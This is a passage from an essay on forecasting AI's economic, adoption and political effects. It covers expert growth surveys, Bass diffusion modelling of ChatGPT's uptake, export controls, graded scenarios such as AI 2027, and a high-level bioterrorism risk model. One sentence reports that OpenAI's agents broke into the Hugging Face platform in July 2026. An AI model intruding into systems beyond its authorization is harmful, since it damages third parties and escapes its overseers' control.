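Economists also expected white-collar jobs to keep their present share of the workforce, about 20%, even after rapid progress. AI experts expected the share to fall to 18% by 2050, and superforecasters expected it to fall to 16%. The economists' forecasts of which occupations would grow by 2030 were unrelated to a standard measure of how much of each occupation's work AI could do. The economists may have been right to consider other factors, such as demand for care workers, but someone who wants to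 know which jobs AI will affect should ask them how they took AI's abilities into account.

The shorter LEAP version of the survey reported computer scientists separately.

| LEAP group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth 2025–29 if rapid | Growth 2045–49 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 23% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
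| Superforecasters | 15% | 3.5% | 3.4% |

Computer scientists thought rapid AI progress was less likely than economists did, but expected more economic growth if it happened. They also expected more growth from moderate progress (3.5% against 2.8%) and slightly more from slow progress. The two groups seem to disagree about how much growth a given level of AI would produce. Greater optimism about AI progress can't explain the computer scientists' higher forecasts, because they were less optimistic about it. They also disagree partly about timing. The gap under rapid progress shrinks from 2 percentage points in the 2020s to 1.5 in the late 2040s, which is consistent with economists expecting the gains to arrive later. Each group had only about 50 members and their answers overlapped a good deal, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

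The economists have the stronger case on the forecast for the 2020s. If growth was 2.5% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to be about 6.7% a year from 2027 to 2029 to average 5% over the five years, and the scenario doesn't require its AI to exist until after that. The forecast for the 2040s can't be checked this way. Economists know how firms adapted to earlier machines, but nobody has seen firms adapt to one that outperforms people at most work.

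Combining the computer scientists' probabilities for each scenario with the economists' growth forecasts for each scenario gives average growth of about 2.7% for 2025–29. This matches each question to the people who study it. Using the economists' probabilities and the computer scientists' growth forecasts instead gives about 3.6%.

### Starting beliefs

Debate hasn't led the two camps to agree. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), by a sceptic of explosive growth, describes a question from the 2022 XPT tournament about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. At first the median superforecaster gave this a 5% chance and the median AI expert 25%. After months of debate, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the experts' hadn't changed. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views spent 20 to 80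 hours each learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction, but their forecasts still didn't converge.

The essay's explanation is that the arguments are weak, so people reasonably stay close to the beliefs they started with. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, gives explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, but it can't show which assumptions are true. If an argument is twice as likely to look convincing when explosive growth is coming as when it isn't, someone who starts with a 5% probability of explosive growth should move to about 10%, and someone who starts at 25% should move to 40%. They still disagree after hearing the same argument. To get from 5% to 25%, the first person would need evidence that is more than six times as likely if explosive growth is coming than if it isn't.

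Economists' starting beliefs come largely from US income per person, which has grown by about 2% a year for well over a century, through electricity, cars and computers. Technologists have watched AI pass one supposed limit after another. Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy, but economists may equally be extrapolating from the technologies they have studied. The century of steady growth is strong evidence if AI resembles those technologies. Whether it does is partly a question about AI, which economists can't answer from their experience with growth data.

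### Economists' record, and the data so far

The closest recent precedent is the computer. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In response, David's paper on electric motors suggested that the gains would come once firms had reorganised. They came about five years after the paper, but diffusion theory hadn't been enough to predict when, and official forecasters didn't foresee the faster growth. In the mid-1990s the Congressional Budget Office expected the economy to grow by a little over 2% a year, and it grew by more than 4% a year for the rest of the decade. The slowdown in productivity growth in the mid-2000s also surprised many forecasters.

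By one estimate that Karger and colleagues cite, information technology added 0.65 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) during the computer boom of the 1990s. In the five years to 2025, total factor productivity grew by about 1% a year. The economists forecast growth of 1.2% a year in the late 2020s and 1.5% in the late 2040s, about 0.2 and 0.5 points faster, so they expected AI to add somewhat less than computers did. Under rapid AI progress, they forecast 2.0% and then 2.5%, increases of about 1 and 1.5 points, which are well above the contribution from computers.

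The clearest early signs of AI's effect on employment are among young workers. A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported a gap of 19% in a larger dataset, but no widespread displacement of workers.

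It isn't certain that AI caused the gap. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found a similar decline among young workers, but it wasn't linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were replacing these workers directly, we would expect the firms using it to have cut back most. Other research found that wages in the most exposed sectors hadn't fallen. That could mean firms were keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners, or that something else was holding back recruitment. Labour economists are well equipped to separate these explanations, and their time is better spent on that than on guessing the unemployment rate in 2040.

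### When past lags stop being a guide

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a common view among people who work on AI that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after arriving, even though electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. An economist who replies that technologies always take decades is assuming that the causes of past delays will still apply. It is better to check each cause separately.

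Some of these causes of delay have already weakened. An AI system reaches an office over its existing internet connection, so nobody has to build power stations or breed seed for each county. Others depend on how capable AI becomes. Firms reorganise slowly because managers have to work out a new process, programmers have to connect the software and staff have to learn it. AI that could do most of this itself would shorten the delay. New companies could also avoid the problem by building their operations around AI from the start, as the owner of a new factory in 1920 could design it around electric motors. An established insurer would then lose customers to a newcomer before it had finished reorganising.

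Other delays would remain even with very capable AI. A drug trial has to run long enough for patients to get better, a transmission line can take ten years, and a hospital can't let AI sign prescriptions until the law allows it. Historical lags are therefore a reasonable guide for medicine, construction and anything else that depends on permits or physical equipment, but a poor one for software and other work that customers buy and receive online.

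China sustained very fast growth for about 25 years, which shows that a whole country can reorganise quickly. But it was moving farm workers into factories and adopting methods that richer countries already used. Nobody has yet worked out how to run an economy in which AI does most of the work.

A forecaster can check whether the delays are shrinking by comparing firms that adopted AI in different years. If firms that started in 2024 took two years to raise output per worker and firms that started in 2026 take six months, the electric motor is no longer a useful precedent for that industry. The forecaster should account for eager firms adopting first, which would normally make later adopters slower.

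## Forecasting how fast people and firms start using AI

Employees have to start using AI before their firm can reorganise its work around it. Market researchers, psychologists and people who sell software all know something about how that happens, but "use" can mean several things. A lawyer who asks a chatbot one question has tried it, a lawyer who drafts letters with it every week is a regular user, and a law firm that buys 50 subscriptions is a paying customer.

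The numbers of people who have tried an AI product, use it weekly, and pay for it can be very different. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports that ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one for every twelve weekly users. Neither figure shows how many people have tried it. The weekly count includes anyone who opened it for the first time this week but leaves out anyone who gave up on it a year ago.

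### The Bass model

Marketing researchers often forecast first use with a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. It assumes that people start using a product either independently, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, or because others already use it. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give the equation as:

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F is the share of the eventual market that has started using the product, and t is the time in years since launch. The parameter p measures independent uptake, and q measures imitation. Solving the equation gives:

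F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Typical values for past products are about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. At launch there is nobody to imitate, so people start using the product at a rate of 3% of the market a year. Once 20% of the market uses it, the rest start at a rate of 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.2, or about 11% a year. The product reaches 4% of its eventual market after one year, 23% after four and 81% after ten. The number of new users per year peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, which is 6.2 years here, and then falls because fewer people are left to start.

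A high q doesn't prove that people copy one another. In *Social Contagion and Income Heterogeneity in New Product Diffusion* (2004), Van den Bulte and Stremersch point out that differences between people can produce the same S-shaped curve. If a phone gets cheaper every year and people buy it as soon as they can afford it, sales can speed up and then slow down without any word of mouth. They found that q was higher relative to p in countries with more unequal incomes.

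### Why the parameters are hard to know

Before a product launches, there is no sales data for estimating p and q, and small errors in them can change the forecast a lot. With p at 0.03 and q at 0.38, forecast uptake after four years is 23%. Halving p to 0.015 lowers that to 13%, and doubling it to 0.06 raises it to 40%.

The usual remedy is to borrow values from similar products. *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) tested this on 21 consumer electronics products launched in the United States after 1995, including digital cameras and smartphones, using 23 older products as precedents. Even the better methods had typical errors of about 50% of a product's average yearly sales, and averages from two published sets of values gave errors of 69% and 103%. A real forecaster would probably do worse, because the study used later sales to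 estimate the size of each market. Choosing the single most similar older product was not significantly better than choosing one at random. The study also found that q, the imitation coefficient in the Bass model, had risen over time, so a value of 0.38 may be too low for a product launched today.

Early sales are a limited guide to how many people will eventually use a product. Suppose one product has a market of 100 million people and the typical parameters, while another has a market of 200 million, with p at 0.015 and q at 0.365. After two years they have 8.5 million and 8.6 million users, too close for a forecaster to tell them apart. After ten years they have 81 million and 127 million. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* reports that fitted models often estimate a market size close to the latest count of users. In realistic conditions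 they can underestimate the market by 20% and overestimate q by 30%.

### What OpenAI's staff expected

By two accounts, OpenAI's employees, who had no sales data, expected far too few people to use ChatGPT. Willison (2023) quotes an article in which the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel report that some employees bet on the number of users in the first week and that the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI said ChatGPT reached a million within five days. techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) describes an internal poll in which most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000, and colleagues called a suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. The two accounts may describe different polls.

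Even after ChatGPT launched, outsiders weren't sure how many people had used it. Korzekwa (2023) traced the claim of 100 million users within two months to estimates by the web-traffic company Similarweb. Willison thought a press report of 30 million was more reliable.

The people who built ChatGPT knew better than anyone what it could do, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Research on the model could show how often its answers were good, but not what the public would want to use it for or whether users would tell their friends. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) warn in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* that developers tend to be too optimistic about their own products, but a forecaster who routinely marked down developers' guesses would have made this one less accurate.

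ChatGPT was unusually easy to try. It ran in a web browser on devices people already owned, was free, and took instructions in plain language, so someone could use it within a minute of hearing about it. By contrast, really new household goods took an average of ten years to take off, according to research cited by Goodwin and colleagues. A market researcher could have noticed ChatGPT's three advantages before the launch without knowing how the model worked, though they wouldn't have been enough to predict a million users.

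ChatGPT's users could also advertise it. Fortune (2025) reports that a new feature went viral in spring 2025 because it could imitate the art of the film-maker Hayao Miyazaki. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the number of users had doubled in a few weeks. The company's published counts show slower growth, from 400 million in February to 500 million at the end of March and 700 million in August (Digital Watch, *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*; Fortune, 2025).

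### Whether ChatGPT spread unusually fast

The answer depends on how large its market will eventually be. The table compares OpenAI's counts with the Bass model's typical values for two possible markets. The 2023 and 2025 conference figures come from Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025), and the last count comes from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (2026).

| Date | Weekly users | Typical product, market of 5.5 billion | Typical product, market of 2 billion |
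|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | 180 million | 70 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 540 million | 200 million |
| October 2025 | over 800 million | 770 million | 280 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | 930 million | 340 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 440 million |

If two-thirds of humanity will eventually use ChatGPT, it has spread about as fast as a typical product. If only 2 billion people will, it reached 60% of them in under four years, while a typical product would take seven and a half. The comparison is rough because the model includes everyone who has started using a product, while OpenAI counts weekly users. Still, the employees may have misjudged the size of the market more than the speed of adoption.

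OpenAI's later expectations were too high. The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT was nearing a billion weekly users, seven months after the date by which the company had aimed to reach that number. CTV News mentions increased competition, which can make a forecast for one product wrong even when a forecast for the whole category is right, because someone who switches from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini still uses an AI assistant. ChatGPT's growth then picked up again, with 200 million more users in two months, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), so a curve fitted in July could easily have put the ceiling too low.

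### When people trust automated advice

Psychologists have studied for years whether people accept advice from machines. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes two influential papers that seem to conflict. A 2015 paper found that people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's, while a 2019 paper found that people preferred a machine's advice. A later review of 163 studies, meant to reconcile them, concluded that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and don't feel they need personal treatment. They tended to favour it for detecting fraud and resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

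*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from about 76,000 participants and found a mild aversion to AI, averaging 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and had nearly disappeared in recent years, especially when people were judging AI's competence. This review found that people were most negative about robots, whereas the first review found them more favourable to physical robots than to algorithms.

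A forecast of ChatGPT's uptake based on the average aversion in these experiments would have been too low. One likely reason is that many of the experiments compare AI with a human adviser, whereas someone with a medical question at midnight may be choosing between a free chatbot and no advice. The need for personal treatment may not keep people away either. The median expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues expected AI to provide daily companionship, one of the most personal uses, for 15% of adults by 2030.

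The research is more useful for predicting where people will object. A bank could reasonably expect less resistance to AI that looks for stolen cards than to AI that interviews loan applicants. There is less evidence about habits. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied more on systems that seemed accurate. But it notes that nobody knew how trust changes over repeated, natural conversations, which is how most people use a chatbot.

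### Use at work

Surveys of AI at work count different things. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, the polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use it, and a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimates the share of working hours in which people use it. Suppose half of all firms use AI, 40% of the employees in those firms use it, and each of those employees uses it for one working hour in eight. Then 50% of firms, 20% of employees and 2.5% of working hours involve AI. A forecaster who mistook one of these figures for another could be wrong by a factor of 20.

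The LEAP survey asked experts what share of US work hours AI would assist. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* gives their median forecasts as 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Todd puts the actual share for 2025 at 5.7%. From there, the share would have to grow by only about 18% a year to match the experts' forecast for the end of 2027, but by 26% a year to match their forecast for the end of 2030. To reach Todd's own forecast of 12% for 2027, it would have to grow by 45% a year.

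A consumer can start using ChatGPT without asking anyone, but an employee may need permission. Somebody has to approve the software, decide which documents it may read and find the money for it. The people who do this in hospitals or banks can say how long it took for earlier software.

### Revenue

Forecasts of spending have also been too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue (usually the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, may prove too high. These comparisons depend on whether companies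 count sales through partners in full or count only their own share.

ChatGPT was therefore late to reach its user target in a year when AI revenue beat forecasts. Many business customers pay by usage, so revenue can grow much faster than the number of users. Ten programmers who each use $2,000 worth of AI agents a month bring in as much revenue as a thousand people with $20 monthly subscriptions. OpenAI said in 2026 that business customers provided more than 40% of its revenue, and that it expected revenue from businesses to match revenue from consumers by the end of the year.

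### Whom to ask about each kind of use

Market researchers are the best people to ask about first use of a product that hasn't launched, but they will learn more from a small public trial than from a survey. People can't easily say whether they would use something they have never seen, and many will wait to hear what others think. If researchers can only run a survey, they can weight the answers by how often similar answers led to purchases. Goodwin and colleagues give example weights of 0.96 for people who say they are most likely to buy and 0.36 for the next group. If 20% of respondents are in the first group and 30% in the second, the forecast from those two groups is that 30% of respondents will buy, not 50%. After launch, any good forecaster with the user counts can extend the trend, preferably making a forecast for each of several possible market sizes.

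The most valuable figures on regular use are usually held by the company that makes the product. A forecaster should ask its product analysts, for example, how many of the people who first tried the product in January were still using it every week in June, and whether people who joined later stayed longer. Psychologists can help explain why people stopped using it.

Questions about spending should go to the managers who approve the bills and to the salespeople who negotiate renewals. A purchasing manager can say what the firm spent last quarter, whether it will renew, and at what price it would switch to a rival. AI researchers can tell the manager which tasks next year's model will probably do reliably, and the manager can then say how much more the firm would pay for it.

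## Forecasting how governments and the public will respond

A purchasing manager can say whether a firm will renew its AI subscription, but not whether the government will let the firm keep using the model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Commerce Department ended the order 18 days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

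Forecasters had no trend to extend here. The United States restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In 2025 it blocked sales of one Nvidia chip in April, agreed to allow those sales in July, and agreed in December to let Nvidia sell a better chip. The order to Anthropic and its reversal followed. Predicting that each move would go in the same direction as the one before would have been right three times out of six.

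Governments also react to one another. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that whether China races or holds back will depend partly on how hard Beijing thinks it is to catch up, which American export controls can change. Events can change the agenda too, and in June 2026 nobody could have known which incident legislators would be discussing by autumn. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and LawAI, a legal research group, later helped hold an event on such failures at which a member of Congress gave the keynote.

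A forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance if governments do nothing and 20% if they act, and they act only when a trusted forecaster says 50% or more. Publishing any number from 50% up makes the chance 20%, and publishing anything lower leaves it at 60%, so no published number can be right. If governments instead respond gradually, and publishing a probability p makes the true chance 0.6 − 0.4p, a published forecast of about 43% would be correct. Finding that number requires knowing how governments react to forecasts.

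Officials come across AI forecasts. For example, the recommendations on the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast episode with former US security officials, included the scenario *AI 2027*. Harford (2026) points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that people often make predictions to shape the future.

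### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It covers each year from 2022 to 2026. In it, companies turn text predictors into chatbots, then into models that write "notes to self" before answering, and then into teams of agents. The scenario also includes AI censorship, widespread AI propaganda, and an internet that splits into ideological camps.

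Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical forecasts held up but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. "Alpha" is an investor's word for an advantage over the market. Nardo thinks some forecasters gained an advantage by taking trends in AI capability seriously when other people thought the results sounded like science fiction, and that this advantage will become less useful as politics, the economy and culture do more to determine what happens with AI.

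An outside grader's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) covers about 35 of the claims for 2022 to 2024. It marks 19 as completely right and six or seven as wrong, with the wrong ones mostly about 2024. The grader spent roughly an hour grading, relied mainly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2027*. The grader also had the impression, from skimming the results, that technical claims did better than social ones.

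Kokotajlo reviewed his essay in an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He agreed that he had "basically missed" on propaganda and was "probably just wrong" about political persuasion. In 2021 many technology companies had seemed to lean left and to moderate discussion accordingly. He extrapolated from this trend, assuming that they would use AI to do more of this moderation and that their opponents would build separate online spaces. Instead, the practice became unfashionable, some companies moved towards Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter.

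He also thinks AI propaganda might be as widespread as he predicted without anyone noticing, because people who run bot farms don't publish their results. Forecasters may never be able to score some political claims.

### How strong the pattern is

Nardo lists five things that the 2021 essay got right, mostly technical, and four that it got wrong, mostly political or cultural. The nine claims are not independent, so such a clear split is more likely to occur by chance than it would be if all 126 ways of choosing the four wrong claims were equally likely. The four errors, about propaganda, persuasion, censorship and a divided internet, all follow from the idea that AI would give people much more control over what others read and believe, so they are closer to one mistake than four. The correct predictions about chatbots, notes and agents are also steps in a single argument.

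The lists leave out some awkward cases. Kokotajlo made a political forecast that America would restrict chip exports to China, and *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the essay's successes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that he expected the restrictions in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He was also wrong about some technical and industrial matters. He thought new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, and that companies would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy.

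Graders can also be more lenient with technical forecasts, because they can give partial credit for progress towards a target. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that its measures of progress had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. This is a reasonable way to grade forecasts about training runs or test scores, but it is much harder to apply to a forecast that a government will nationalise an industry.

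### AI 2027 and China

The clearest political forecast in *AI 2027* that people can already check is that China's leader will begin to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. In the scenario, companies start sharing information immediately, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by one company. The collective uses almost half of China's AI compute and is building a huge data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power station.

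Nardo counts this as wrong because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. The full merger wasn't due until 2027, but the first steps are late. Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) describes a milder national policy, which requires very large AI clusters to develop in step with their power supply. The state is influencing where companies build data centres, but that doesn't require rivals to share their chips.

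*AI 2027* drew on political expertise through about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and through feedback from dozens of specialists in AI governance. But experts in AI regulation may know little about how the Chinese government deals with private technology companies. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the China analyst Kendra Schaefer says that American chip controls are pushing the Chinese government towards policies for using compute more efficiently. In *AI 2027*, the government responds to the same chip shortage by pooling the chips. This doesn't show that Schaefer would have predicted better, because the plan she was reading didn't exist when the scenario came out.

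Traders on a small play-money Manifold market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, at one point gave nationalisation a 9% chance. They seem to have done better than *AI 2027*, although the scenario never gave a probability. A story with ten steps, each 70% likely given the earlier ones, has less than a 3% chance of coming true. Kokotajlo makes the same point about his own stories. *AI 2027* would have to state a probability for each political step before anyone could tell whether its forecasts were overconfident.

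### Other forecasters

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, published a long essay in 2024 that predicted AGI by 2027. Two graders disagree about its worst error. A scorecard that shares the essay's name, *Situational Awareness* (2026), lists the forecast that open-source models would fade, which matters for competition with China. *How did Leopold do?* lists the revenue forecast, which was $100 billion a year by mid-2026, when the highest-earning company had reached $60 billion. Neither error is about how capable AI would become, which fits Nardo's argument, but Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo have similar backgrounds and outlooks.

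In the AI Digest survey of 421 people, the median forecasts for most test scores in 2025 were close to the actual results. The respondents were less accurate about how many Americans would name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast was 2%, while the actual share rose from about 0.4% to about 0.6%. A forecast of no change would have been much closer. Metaculus' *Share saying tech most important problem in 2025 survey* shows an estimate of 1.15%, which was also too high.

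The same people, who overestimated voters' response to AI, forecast annualised revenue of $16 billion for three leading AI companies. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. This supports the view that technical forecasters do worse outside their subject, but the evidence comes from two questions, and the AI Digest recruited most of the respondents through its own newsletter and posts on X.

A specialist in public opinion might have noticed that the poll question counts only people who name technology ahead of prices, immigration and everything else. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but that kind of worry barely shows up when people can name only one problem.

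### The people who built the internet

In 1968 J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had helped start the project that became the internet's forerunner, published *The Computer as a Communication Device*. They correctly predicted that people far apart would form online communities around shared interests. They also wrote, perhaps half-jokingly, that unemployment could "disappear from the face of the earth forever" because adapting the network's software would create so much work.

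They were more careful about the politics. They said that the network's effect on society would depend on whether being online was a privilege or a right, but didn't predict which it would be. Later enthusiasts were bolder. The programmer John Gilmore said in 1993 that the internet "interprets censorship as damage and routes around it", but China later built an extensive system for blocking foreign websites.

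John Gilmore said that the internet routes around censorship. He understood how the network sent data around a broken link, but a government can order every company that runs the links to block the same site. Political experience didn't guarantee a better forecast. In 2000 President Bill Clinton, who could consult any China specialist in the American government, compared controlling the internet in China to nailing jelly to a wall. People repeat both remarks because they turned out to be wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often technologists or politicians were wrong.

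### AI law from 2024 to 2026

Respondents to the LEAP survey forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave it a 50% chance by 2030.

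The survey closed on 10 June 2026, two days before the order to Anthropic. The order didn't count, because the company had already released both models. Panellists who expected a late restriction had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its release, and the order fits that argument. Those who expected early action were right that the government was ready to intervene. An export-control lawyer could have told both groups that the Commerce Department can act quickly without a new law, and might have suggested a broader question.

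On 18 December 2025, the crowd in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 9% chance that the US would introduce new or expanded export controls on AI chips, cloud computing or models before the end of the year. Only two weeks remained, so the low probability mainly reflected how rarely governments do much in that time, and it is weak evidence about 2026.

The EU AI Act, which took effect in 2024, sets a date for each group of duties. Those dates are good evidence and seem to make European law easier to predict, but legislators can change them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Some LEAP panellists expected the first restriction to come from the Act's Article 93, which gives the Commission powers over general-purpose models from August 2026. An EU lawyer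 could check whether those powers can stop a model before its release or only after.

In the United States, the main dispute was whether Congress would override state AI laws. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* says the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a measure from a budget bill in 2025. Its lawyers thought another attempt would probably need to include real federal rules to have a realistic chance. Supporters were trying to add the measure to a defence bill at the time, and Transformer reported that attempt's defeat in early December. The lawyers' judgement held up, but President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, which moved much of the dispute to the courts. State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation* lists what to watch in the courts, beginning with which states a new federal task force sues.

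State law can be hard to forecast too. New York's legislature passed an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Transformer reported that the governor then proposed replacing its entire text with the wording of a California law. A forecaster could have correctly predicted whether the act would be signed and still been wrong about what it would require of companies.

The White House accord of September 2026 was another kind of response, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord wouldn't have counted under LEAP's question about restrictions either, although some panellists had argued that voluntary restraint would replace government action. By then Congress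 had several major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but had passed none of them.

### How political experts have done

Political experts' probabilities are not reliable enough to use on their own. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics, and published the results in 2005. Harford summarises the forecasts as barely better than those of "dart-throwing chimps". Events that the experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time. Specialists did little better than well-informed people from other fields, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat both.

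Later tournaments showed that some people can forecast politics well. CSET's *Future Indices* recounts that the first superforecasters came from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which won a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament. Most of the tournament's questions resolved within a year. Harford describes the ForecastBench index, on which answering 50% to everything scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, which is far above 50 but closer to it than to 100.

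Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change, in a study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* reviews forecasts that Tetlock collected from experts in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. One plausible reason is that a weapons programme takes years and leaves evidence that a specialist can recognise, such as reactors and enrichment plants, while a border can move after a sudden collapse or war.

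AI policy questions differ in how much evidence forecasters have to work with. A regulator preparing to enforce a law produces draft rules, budgets and job advertisements. A president's decision to suspend a model after a security scare may come with almost no advance evidence. For longer-term political questions, LEAP's median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. No group has a track record that would justify much confidence in such a forecast.

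### What to ask specialists and generalists

Legal and legislative specialists can explain what a government can do and how. For a bill in Congress, a forecaster could ask them which committee has to approve it, who can block it, and which larger bill its supporters could attach it to. For an agency, the forecaster could ask what powers it already has, how soon it could use them, and how a court would probably respond.

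Regional specialists can judge whether the politics in a scenario are plausible. Someone who thinks China will pool its AI chips could ask a China scholar which body would give the order, how it has treated private companies before, and what local governments would lose. The answers may be more useful than the scholar's public essays, which can be too general to help with a forecast. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, six fellows share the theme that the year's decisions will affect where power and opportunity end up, but that would be true whatever happened.

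Generalists are better than insiders at turning inside information into a probability. Only a few per cent of the bills introduced in Congress become law, so a generalist might start at 3%. Suppose a congressional aide then reports that the committee's chair is backing the bill. If such backing is ten times as common among bills that pass as among those that fail, the forecast should rise to about 24%. The aide might well have said 60%, because he or she spends every day with people who want the bill to pass.

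Because events determine what lawmakers take up, it also helps to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance that Congress passes a licensing law within a year of an AI-assisted attack that causes $1 billion in damage. The aide can say which bills are ready if such an attack happens, but the likelihood of the attack is a question for computer security experts.

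## Judging the risk that AI helps attackers in biology and computer security

For a $1 billion AI-assisted attack to happen, someone has to want to do the harm, AI has to help them do something they couldn't otherwise do, they have to supply whatever skill and materials AI can't, and the defences have to fail. Different people have the evidence about each of these conditions, so a computer security expert can't estimate the chance of such an attack from knowledge of networks alone.

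| Link | Who has evidence in biology | Who has evidence in computer security |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants to do harm | intelligence analysts, terrorism researchers | police, intelligence analysts, companies that track criminal groups |
| AI adds to that person's ability | AI specialists, and researchers who run trials with people | the same |
| Skill and materials still needed | laboratory scientists | people who test networks by breaking into them |
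| Defences | biosecurity specialists, and testers of AI safeguards | network defenders, software makers, and testers of AI safeguards |

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put numbers on these links for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. In simplified form, the calculation is:

yearly chance of an epidemic = able people × share who try × chance that an attempt spreads

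"Able people" means those who could make the virus without anyone stopping them. Righetti estimates that AI that can teach laboratory skills and help plan attacks would raise their number from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. The number of able people would grow 11-fold but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti thinks people without a doctorate in laboratory biology are less likely to try, and most of the newly able people lack one.

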